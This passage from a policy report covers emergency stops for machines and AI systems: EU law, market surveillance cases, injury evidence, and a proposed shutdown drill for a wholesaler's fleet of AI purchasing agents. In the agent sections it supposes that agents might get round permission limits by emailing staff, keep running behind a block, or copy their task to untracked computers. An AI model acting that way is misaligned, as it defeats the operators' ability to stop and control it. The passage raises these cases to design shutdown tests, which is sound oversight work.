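The new requirements will cover only AI systems that count as high-risk because they are safety components or are themselves machinery products. These systems must also belong to a category that requires outside assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" could therefore determine both who tests a component and whether it needs the AI stop. If a frozen model does not need a notified body, it may not need the AI stop either.

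The 2026 amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety function. Recital 7 excludes functions intended solely to optimise performance, such as planning faster paths for the robot. But the amended definition of a safety component still includes a part whose failure endangers people, so a path planner that could swing the arm into a worker is less clearly exempt than the recital suggests. The press's ordinary emergency stop must stop the robot whether or not the planner is exempt.

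### Industry and trade unions on the move

The German machine builders' association, VDMA, argued that the AI Act burdened its members with "double regulation" because machine safety was already strictly regulated, according to Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. VDMA became less enthusiastic about the move as legislators added conditions to it. During the negotiations, it wrote that it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution. The final text could turn out to be a halfway solution, since manufacturers know which laws apply but not what the new AI requirements will be.

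industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, opposed the move, calling the political agreement of May 2026 "a dangerous turning point for European industrial workers". It had earlier asked for evidence that keeping machinery in Section A placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers.

EAKL's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026) reproduces a more specific objection from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which considered the move unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicated paperwork. Recital 37 of the amendment supports part of this argument, as it explains that makers can integrate the AI Act's risk and quality management into their existing systems. That would have reduced paperwork, but makers would still have had to follow two laws written by different experts for different purposes.

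The ETUC also warned that the deal would exempt AI safety components in industrial machines from the Act's essential requirements. This overstated the final law, which obliges the Commission to reproduce the relevant requirements. Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the ETUC were more careful in a later Social Europe article, *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*, which compared the Machinery Regulation to a lay-by where AI safeguards will wait until replacement rules are ready.

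The amendment that moved machinery out of Section A also postponed the AI Act's requirements for other Annex I products until August 2028, so a press left in Section A would have waited just as long. But the move could lengthen the wait if the Commission misses its deadline. Machinery makers will have no equivalent duties until the delegated acts take effect, whereas the Act's requirements would have applied automatically. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning machines, including section 1.2.1, will apply from January 2027.

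Industry groups had wanted to delay some of those rules as well. In CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, the ETUC opposed their calls to postpone the requirements on cybersecurity and the assessment of AI.

EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, takes a more neutral view in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It wrote in August 2026 that the legislators aimed to reorganise the duties without removing them, and that the result would depend on delegated acts still to come. The words "relevant" and "reflected" give the Commission considerable discretion. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), for example, lists the key duties that the new rules must reflect but does not name human oversight. Article 14, which covers human oversight, does belong to the part of the AI Act that the Commission has to carry over, so unions and manufacturers should look for it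 in the draft.

### A general AI model has no movement space

However well a software company built the stop for the wholesaler's 400 purchasing agents, it could not certify that stop under machinery law. The model behind the agents is not a machine. The program that blocks their outgoing orders cannot be a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, because a safety component has to belong to a product that the Regulation covers.

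The method is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. A notified body can assess the camera because its maker has specified what it should detect, where it will operate and how it must respond. Developers sell general-purpose models for tasks that customers have not yet identified, so a certificate for the model alone could not confirm that it stays within its task.

The wholesaler can define its agents' task by limiting their permissions, and an examiner could test whether a fixed program enforces those limits. A robot arm cannot move past the edge of its space, but an agent could get around its limits by emailing an employee to place a forbidden order, and the fixed program would record no violation.

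When a manufacturer builds a general model into a machine, the Regulation applies to the model through the machine. The maker of a driverless forklift steered by such a model has to keep the forklift within its defined space, whatever the model outputs. If the model also performs a safety function, the forklift must log each new version of the model. This would be difficult with a hosted model that its developer can change without notice. The developer would have to agree to keep the current version running unchanged until the forklift maker has tested the next one.

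## Enforcing stop requirements: inspections, recalls and penalties

In May 2026 the British government published a *Product Safety Report* on a packaging machine that seals film onto containers. The machine had an emergency stop button, but its control circuit had no emergency stop relay, so the machine could not stop safely and reliably in an emergency. Its rotating table was also unguarded and could trap people's hands.

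The fault was in the cabinet, where few buyers look. Even without the relay's checks, the button might still have stopped the table on an ordinary day, so a buyer who tried it could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reported the case. The manufacturer warned its customers, who were told to contact it about modifications. The published measures do not include a recall. A second *Product Safety Report* covers one of the same manufacturer's machines, which forms, fills and seals bags and has no suitable emergency stop. A third, the *Product Safety Report* (2026) on the manufacturer's filling, capping and labelling machines, lists no fault in the stop but describes enclosure doors that people can open while the machine is running.

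### From the maker's declaration to a ban

Manufacturers can sell most machines after declaring for themselves that the machines meet legal requirements. The EU Product Compliance Network's *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) explains that no authority has to approve a product first. National market surveillance authorities check a selection of products afterwards, either on their own initiative or after an accident, a complaint or a tip from customs.

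Machinery ADCO's *Good Practice Guide on Market Surveillance Interventions* (2014) sets out what should happen next. Machinery ADCO is the group in which national machinery authorities coordinate their work. Its guide predates the current market surveillance regulation, but the 2025 guidance has similar stages. For a press with a faulty stop, they would be:

1. The authority that finds the fault enters the case in ICSMS, a database that EU authorities share. Authorities elsewhere can then avoid repeating the work.
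2. It tells the manufacturer which legal requirements the press fails, and asks for comments and the relevant part of the technical file.
3. It asks the manufacturer to solve the problem voluntarily by a deadline, throughout Europe. It may ask for a correction but should not prescribe how to make it.
4. If that fails, it issues an order. A withdrawal takes the press out of the supply chain, and a recall brings back presses that customers already have.
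5. If it restricts a press that is also made or sold in another member state, it notifies the Commission, which decides whether the measure is justified. Other member states then act on that decision.

If the authority confirms a serious risk at any stage, it must also send an alert through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products (called RAPEX in 2014). National law sets the penalties, so a manufacturer can face a heavier penalty for the same faulty stop in one country than in another.

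This system works better for mass-produced goods such as toasters than for large industrial machines such as presses. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* advises authorities to concentrate, where possible, on products made in large quantities. It also notes that inspectors may be unable to examine a large industrial machine fully until it is assembled at the customer's factory. By then the buyer has paid for the machine and may have workers waiting to use it.

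### Three machines that reached the Commission

Germany banned sales of a Chinese-made wire stripping machine that had no emergency stop and qualified for neither legal exemption from the requirement. Its drive belt was exposed, and hands could reach the rollers. The European Commission upheld the ban in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/382* (2016).

A poultry plucking machine from the same Berlin distributor had no switch. The operator started it by plugging in its 3.4-metre cable and stopped it by pulling out the plug. Walking the length of the cable takes about two seconds at 1.6 metres per second, and someone whose sleeve was caught in the machine might not be able to reach the plug. The machine also started by itself when power returned after a cut. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/2182* (2015) found the German ban on this machine justified too. The distributor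 did not reply to the Commission in either case.

The third manufacturer, Brunswick, contested the action against it. In August 2013 Sweden had banned its bowling pinsetter, the machine that clears and resets the pins, and ordered the withdrawal of those already sold. The emergency stop sign was upside down, but the more serious fault was that an operator could restart the machine without being able to see whether anyone was in the danger zone.

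Brunswick replied that nobody had reported an accident and that other countries had found the view adequate for an operator who took reasonable care. The European Commission rejected this argument in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1960* (2018) because even a careful operator could not check an area that was out of sight. An AI provider might similarly point to a lack of reported accidents when its staff cannot see what its agents are doing.

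That decision came more than five years after the ban. Brunswick then sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the action in September 2021. In April 2023, almost ten years after the ban, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Brunswick's appeal in *Case C-694/21 P* (2023). By 2015 Brunswick had corrected the faults at only one bowling centre. Sweden had also decided, because of the cost, not to require a better view of the danger zone on machines already in use.

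In all three cases the authorities found other faults, such as missing guards, so the decisions do not show whether a country would have banned a well-guarded machine for an inadequate emergency stop alone.

### What the inspection figures show

In the undated appeal *European textile machinery industry*, Europe's textile machinery makers call for more inspections and stricter market surveillance. They write that three out of four inspections recorded in ICSMS find non-compliant machinery, and they list badly implemented emergency stops among the usual faults. They have a commercial interest in stricter surveillance because they compete with imports from China, Türkiye and India. They name these countries as the main sources of non-compliant machines, based on a survey of producers in their own industry.

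The textile makers took their figure from the European Commission's online scoreboard. The current version, *Market surveillance*, covers 2024. Its commentary also says that checks find a significant share of non-compliance, without giving a percentage, but attributes this to authorities getting better at choosing what to check. It adds that some countries probably under-reported in the early years, which weakens the makers' claim that Germany, the Czech Republic, Sweden and Spain have sharply increased their investigations.

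Targeted inspections overstate how common non-compliance is. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 machines on sale in a country, or 5%, are non-compliant. Inspectors follow up complaints about 100 machines and find that 75 are non-compliant, which is fifteen times the true rate. A random check of 100 machines would have found about five.

The textile makers' own account suggests that this is happening. They say the last published assessment of machinery surveillance, from 2013, showed that authorities inspected machinery only after a warning or a complaint. Such inspections should produce a high detection rate whether the market as a whole is good or bad, and many faulty machines could still go unnoticed. In the example, inspectors miss 425 of the 500.

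The evidence that checks are rare is better. Many member states carry out fewer than 500 a year, and customs checked only 82 items per million in 2024, or about 1 in 12,000, according to Orgalim's *The European Product Act* (2026). Orgalim represents Europe's technology industries, which gain from stricter checks on imports, but it cites Commission data for both figures. It argues that authorities neglect products sold to businesses because they wrongly assume such products are more likely to comply.

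Orgalim wants minimum criteria for checks, and an EU market surveillance authority to supplement the national authorities. In June, the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) expected the Commission to propose revised market surveillance rules in the third quarter of 2026.

The EU AI Act also relies on market surveillance authorities, and Orgalim expects the Act to add to their work. An authority that relied on complaints would learn little about how many AI stops work. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* says that random selection can help when little is known about a product, as is the case with most AI systems. If an authority tested 100 randomly selected high-risk systems and found 20 without a working stop, it could estimate that roughly 12% to 28% of all high-risk systems lack one.

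### What an inspector can check

The faults in these machines were easy to demonstrate, even though some of the disputes about them lasted for years.

| Machine | Fault | What would reveal it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sealer | Stop button without a relay | Opening the cabinet | Warning to customers, advice on modifications |
| Form, fill and seal machine | No suitable emergency stop | Looking for the control and trying it | Warning to customers, advice on modifications |
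| Wire stripper | No emergency stop | Looking at the machine | Sales ban |
| Poultry plucker | No switch, and restart when power returns | Cutting the power and restoring it | Sales ban |
| Pinsetter | Restart without a view of the danger zone | Standing at the control panel | Sales ban and withdrawal |

None of these checks depends on the manufacturer's word. For an AI stop, that means getting evidence from outside the system being stopped.

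### A stop test for the agent fleet

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, H.R. 9917 and NC12 do not set out a test procedure. One for the wholesaler's 400 purchasing agents could work like this:

1. **List everything that can act.** The wholesaler lists every server, account and scheduled task that can place an order or use the model. The inspector compares the list with the cloud company's bill, the model host's usage records and the suppliers' records of active logins. If the bill includes a server that is not on the list, the fleet fails before the drill begins.
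2. **Make the orders harmless.** The program that releases outgoing orders adds a test mark to each one, and suppliers agree not to ship marked orders. The agents cannot see the mark, so they have no sign that this is a drill. Everyone sets their clocks to the same source.
3. **Introduce faults.** An engineer freezes the agent program on several servers. At the moment of the stop, the engineer also disconnects one of the two cloud regions from the office.
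4. **Stop the fleet.** The inspector chooses the time without warning and asks whoever is on duty to use the stop. The inspector records how long that person takes to act and starts the clock when they press the button.
5. **Count what arrives.** Suppliers count orders by time of arrival. From the connected region, none may arrive after 5 seconds. The disconnected region has 30 seconds, because its agents stop only when their permission expires.
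6. **Look behind the block.** After two minutes, when every agent should have shut down, the inspector redirects the outgoing connection to a dummy supplier that records orders and discards them. Nothing should arrive. The model host also checks for requests from the wholesaler's accounts, and the suppliers check for logins.
7. **Release the stop.** Nothing may start until someone gives a separate start command.

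Each region places 20 orders a second, so at most 100 orders should arrive from the connected region and 600 from the other. If suppliers count 900, the fleet fails, even if the wholesaler's own screen showed it stopping on time.

The sixth step is necessary because a working block can hide agents that are still running behind it, just as a working contactor can hide a welded one. Suppose orders stop after 3 seconds, but the model host records 30 requests a minute for the next 15 minutes. Suppliers would notice nothing, but some agents would still be running and might find another way to buy, such as email.

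The observation period has to last longer than the slowest process that could restart the orders. If access tokens last 15 minutes, 20 minutes is a reasonable minimum. A 20-minute check would miss a task that runs once a day, so the inspector should also check the list of scheduled tasks, or run a copy of the system for more than 24 hours with the stop on.

Even a perfect result in the drill proves less than the same result on a press, because the inspector can see the whole press. The drill shows that nothing is running on accounts that somebody bills or monitors, but an agent could have copied its task to a computer that no one has on record. The drill also costs more than a press test. Half an hour without purchasing delays 72,000 orders, so a company has a reason to postpone the drill unless a rule sets the interval.

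### Penalties, audits and drills

A penalty deters only if the chance of being caught is high enough. The textile makers estimate that safety measures add 10% to 30% to the cost of producing a machine. They give no source, and the estimate covers guards and all other safety measures as well as the stop. On those figures, a manufacturer that leaves the measures out of a €100,000 machine saves €10,000 to €30,000. If authorities catch 1 such machine in 100, the fine for each machine caught would have to exceed €1 million to €3 million to make cheating unprofitable. More inspections would reduce the fine needed, and a ban on the whole model may be a stronger threat.

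H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. Congress, would not need such a multiplier. Its $500 million revenue threshold limits it to large companies, so the government could probably test all of them each year. But the bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown capability. Its mandatory audit comes only after an emergency order, so the first full test of the stop could be a real emergency. The Secretary of Homeland Security could investigate and subpoena documents earlier. The voluntary shutdown standards due within 180 days of enactment could also recommend drills.

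The bill's daily penalties run into millions of dollars, which is high enough to matter, but a clause on minor violations and technical defects could undo much of their effect. Under that clause, a company that corrects such a problem within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law. If a software update disabled a company's shutdown function and nobody tested it for a year, the company could discover the defect when an order arrived, repair it three weeks later, and argue that it owed nothing.

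Because the 30-day period starts only when a company discovers a defect, companies have a reason not to look for defects. Another provision partly offsets this by requiring the Secretary to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty. A better clause would start the period on the date of a compulsory drill and would not excuse a defect that prevented the company from obeying an order.

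Clause NC12 in the UK Parliament text, unlike the American bill, calls for "regular emergency exercises" to ensure that data centres can safely receive and implement a shutdown direction. These would test the people and the communication channel as well as the switch. But the clause leaves the interval between exercises to later regulations, and it does not expressly require those regulations to set a time limit or a standard of proof. An operator might try to satisfy it with a meeting at which staff talk through the procedure.

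Read literally, the clause would also let ministers take powers to close premises when they reasonably believed an operator had committed the offence of skipping its drills, even if there was no AI emergency. Closing a data centre over a missed drill would be disproportionate and could cause the disruption to essential services that the clause is meant to prevent. A daily fine until the operator passes the drill would suit the offence better.

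## Evidence on whether emergency stops prevent injuries

No study appears to have measured how many injuries emergency stops prevent. European law has required them since 1989, but the case for them rests on engineering reasoning, accident reports and a few small experiments.

An emergency stop can halt a machine before it touches anyone. It can also shorten the time a machine keeps crushing or pulling a person it has caught. But it may do harm if people trust it too much or wear it out by using it as an ordinary off switch.

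### Why successful stops leave no record

Suppose workers press emergency stops in 1,000 dangerous situations a year. Nobody is hurt in 950 of them, and only the 50 that end in an injury enter the accident records. Someone who reads only those records will conclude that the stop failed every time, although it may have worked in 95% of cases.

Accident records often contain little detail even about failures to prevent injury. Quebec has more than 12,000 accidents with industrial machines a year, but the statistics do not describe how they happened, according to *Development of the profile of accidents related to industrial machines*, from the province's occupational safety research institute (IRSST). IRSST's *Comparative analysis of machine accidents in the maintenance and production phase* notes that the data also do not separate accidents in production from those in maintenance.

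Investigators' reports contain more detail, but reviews of them mostly cover guards and lockout. *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts* (Chinniah, 2015) reviews 106 such reports from Quebec, covering 75 fatal and 31 serious accidents between 1990 and 2011. *Practices and needs of machinery designers and manufacturers in safety of machinery* (Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues, 2021) lists easy access to moving parts among the design faults behind those accidents.

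Chinniah also summarises a French study of 457 accidents with automated machines. Emergency stops, lockout procedures and other preventive measures were present in 20% of the cases. We can't judge whether they work without knowing how many comparable machines had them. If 80% did, the figure would suggest that the measures prevent many accidents, but if only 10% did, it would suggest that they are useless or worse.

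Emergency stops also tend to be introduced together with guards and training, which makes their own effect hard to isolate. *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program* (Parker, Yamin and colleagues, 2016) describes a US programme in which insurance consultants inspected about 1,900 machines at 160 small metalworking firms, advised the owners and inspected again a year later. The average machine safety score rose from 73% to 79%, but the score combined emergency stops with guards, wiring and other items, and it measured safeguards, not injuries. The programme also had no control group, because Parker and colleagues thought it unethical to find dangerous machines and not tell the owner.

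Evidence on a single safeguard can conflict too. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* describes a 2017 study suggesting that modular blade guards reduce the risk of injury by about 85%. National injury data showed no reduction as more saws came with these guards. Both findings could be right if many owners take the guards off. The effect of an emergency stop should be even harder to detect, because people rarely press it, whereas a guard left on the saw is in place for every cut.

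### Stopping the machine before it touches anyone

Several experiments have measured how fast people press a stop when a robot moves unexpectedly. Most concern programming and maintenance, when a technician may have to stand close to a powered arm.

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes a Japanese experiment from 1984 in which a robot moved towards people who had told it to rise. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop. Someone two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 14 centimetres a second would travel about 20 centimetres, and a technician's face may be only 20 to 30 centimetres away. At 25 centimetres a second, the American and international limit at the time, the arm would travel about 36 centimetres and hit the technician.

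In a pilot experiment, Helander and colleagues asked nine men to press a button whenever a robot arm went past its target. The arm overran by an average of 6 centimetres when moving at 15 centimetres a second, and by 10.9 centimetres when moving at 45 centimetres a second. The men reacted sooner to the faster movement, probably because it was easier to see, but not soon enough to offset the arm's higher speed.

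In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) found that the overrun also grew when the light was dim, when people had a more demanding task, or when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Four of the nine participants were industrial workers. Based on these results, Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 centimetres a second.

In Japan, *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged* (Fukaya, 1993) compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four in their early twenties. Participants reacted faster when they had a hand on a robot than when they watched it. In a preliminary test, people who relied on hearing missed 30% of its movements at 0.5 metres and 50% at 1.5 metres.

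Fukaya estimated that a technician would have about 0.5 seconds to stop the arm. To allow for slow responses, Fukaya added three standard deviations to each average response time. By that measure, both age groups needed about 0.5 seconds when they only monitored the robot. When they also had another task, the younger group needed 0.56 seconds and the older group 0.86.

Conditions in these laboratories were better than in most factories, because the participants knew that the robot would misbehave and seldom had to wait long for it to do so. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, gave twelve young men 20 practice stops and placed them behind a barrier. After noticing the fault, they took another 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average to move a hand to the button on a portable control. Collins remarks that people in industry rarely press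 the button, so a real technician would have much less practice.

The experiments are good evidence that a person who watches a slow machine closely, with a stop at hand, can prevent contact with it. They give no estimate of how often this happens at work, and the samples were very small.

Accident studies suggest that people are often badly placed to press an emergency stop. *Moving Parts of Machines*, in the ILO Encyclopaedia, reviews Swedish research on automated production, much of it by Tomas Backström and Marianne Döös. In one study of 177 accidents, 84% involved a machine part starting unexpectedly. Most studies found that between a third and two thirds of accidents happened while someone was correcting a production fault, such as a jammed part. A worker doing this with both hands in the machine can hardly reach the stop button.

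*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) found a similar pattern in 369 Korean robot accidents between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% of them, and some workers were removing unwanted material without having properly stopped the robot. These workers needed lockout more than an emergency stop button within reach. Chinniah cites a US study of 592 fatal lockout-related incidents, which found that nobody had attempted lockout in 70% of them.

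### Shortening an entrapment

The most direct evidence comes from investigations of individual accidents, many of them by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). In a Massachusetts case that NIOSH published, a conveyor pulled a man's arm in up to the shoulder. No emergency stop was within reach of his work area. The colleague who heard him shout did not know how to turn off the conveyor and had to leave him to find help.

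OSHA's *Employee caught in conveyor system* describes a similar accident in 1989. A trapped worker asked a colleague to switch off the conveyor, but the colleague had to go elsewhere to do it. Metal bars on the belt broke the trapped man's ribs. A stop within the colleague's reach would very probably have shortened both entrapments, although nobody can tell how much less serious the injuries would have been.

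Having a stop nearby is not always enough:

- **The stop does not work.** A New Jersey recycling worker fell onto a moving belt in 1999 and suffocated under a load of plastic. The conveyor's emergency switch was out of order, according to NIOSH's *Recycling Plant Laborer Engulfed by a Load of Plastics on a Conveyor*.
- **Nobody is there to use it.** In NIOSH's *Factory Worker Entangled in Conveyor Belt Rollers*, a supervisor went looking for an 18-year-old who had not come back from a break. The supervisor cut the power at once on finding him in the rollers, but he had no pulse.
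- **Stopping does not free the person.** In NIOSH's *Factory Worker Caught in Overhead Conveyor While Hanging Transformers*, a supervisor heard the victim call out and pressed the emergency stop immediately. The conveyor could not run backwards, so a welder had to cut it open, and the man died.

The last case shows why machinery law requires an emergency stop to start or permit protective movements where necessary.

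These reports cannot give a success rate for emergency stops because NIOSH's programme investigates deaths, and so leaves out cases where a colleague presses the button in time and the trapped worker escapes with a bruised arm. After another conveyor death in Massachusetts, NIOSH investigators advised manufacturers to guard all moving parts and to "consider" pull-cable emergency stops, so they too treated the stop as secondary.

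SawStop table saws do record when their automatic stop works. A brake stops the blade when it touches skin, and an electronic cartridge in the brake stores data about the event. UL's *Table Saw Hazard Study on Finger Injuries Due to Blade Contact* (2015) drew on 1,316 entries in the manufacturer's database. The entries are not a random sample, and some depend on what users reported, but they include accidents that the brake kept from becoming worse.

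Contact triggers the brake, so the brake cannot prevent it. The US product safety regulator, CPSC, proposed and later dropped a rule that would have limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres. A finger moving at 10 centimetres a second covers that distance in 0.035 seconds, less than a third of the time Collins's participants needed just to reach a button. The saw data are therefore evidence for automatic stops, not for emergency stop buttons.

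### False reassurance and everyday misuse

A stopped machine can look safer than it is. In one death that NIOSH investigated, a worker found a colleague pinned by a stationary conveyor belt. When the worker tried to free him, the belt moved, and the worker had to radio the control room to stop it. In a related sequence from the Swedish research, someone frees a jammed part and the machine receives an automatic signal to start.

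An emergency stop could give the same false impression if people treat it as a substitute for lockout. Nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

There also seems to be no study of how often workers use the emergency stop as an ordinary off switch. The robot industry clearly expects some workers to do this, since the 2025 robot standard added a gentler stop partly to discourage it. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, published by the robot industry's American trade association, likewise recommends a separate "safety-stop" to remove the temptation to take short cuts. The main harm from this misuse would be wear on the button.

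The closest evidence on how people treat safety equipment concerns guards. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues questioned about 1,000 German safety experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the association of German accident insurers, the experts estimated that people had permanently or temporarily disabled protective devices on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines.

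DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, based on a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, puts the figure at 27.2%, including 10% defeated permanently. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because both figures are estimates and the later survey recruited respondents through trade fairs, journals and social media. About a quarter of them knew of an accident that resulted from defeating a safeguard. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) estimates roughly 10,000 injuries a year.

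The later survey did not ask about emergency stops, but 45% of respondents thought people often or permanently disabled movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. If people disable devices because they get in the way, they would seldom disable an emergency stop, which does not interrupt work until someone presses it.

Managers matter too. Where they tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that people had disabled safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere.

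### What to record about AI stops

AI rules could easily repeat the gap in the machine records. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and H.R. 9917 would require a company to preserve telemetry after a shutdown order. Neither duty covers a stop used early enough to prevent an incident.

Software can keep a better record at little cost. The wholesaler could log the following from the first day its purchasing agents run:

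| Record | Details for the purchasing fleet |
|---|---|
| Each use | Date and time, including false alarms, drills and attempts that failed |
| Trigger | A person, the spending monitor or an expired permission, and what the person or monitor had detected |
| Delay | Time from the first faulty order to the stop command, and from the command to the last order |
| What was still running | Agents, queued orders, valid access tokens and tasks at other companies |
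| Harm | Faulty orders sent, blocked and cancelled, and what they cost |

The program that blocks outgoing orders should automatically write the log to storage that the agents cannot change. As with the saw's cartridge, the basic facts would then not depend on anyone's memory. A person would still have to add what they noticed and why they acted.

The harm a stop averted can only be estimated, because it depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose staff stop the fleet while it is sending 40 faulty orders a second, and the daily spending cap would have halted it two minutes later. The stop averted 120 × 40 = 4,800 faulty orders. The log should record the facts behind this estimate so that someone else can check it.

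The wholesaler also needs to record the faults that nobody stopped. If there are 40 successful stops in the log, and a later review of orders finds 10 faults that ended only when the budget ran out, people stopped 40 of the 50 faults. Without the review, the stop would appear to have worked every time.

People may avoid using the stop if every use is logged and their manager counts false alarms against them. Similarly, Helander and colleagues predict that robot operators under pressure to keep the line moving will wait for stronger signs of danger before they press the stop. Their prediction comes from a theoretical model, but it is a good reason to promise staff that a mistaken stop will not count against them. The log should also record how long each restart took, since a slow restart adds to the pressure not to stop.

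A company could separate the effect of the stop from the effects of other safeguards by introducing them at different times. The wholesaler might add a new automatic monitor in one cloud region a month before adding it in the other, then compare the losses. The delay would be acceptable when the only harm is unwanted office supplies, but not when the system could injure people.

One company will rarely have enough cases to learn much. If the wholesaler uses its stop four times a year, it will need 25 years to collect 100 cases. Fifty companies with similar fleets would collect 200 in a year, so a drafter should require them to send their logs, in a common format, to a regulator or another body that can publish the combined results.
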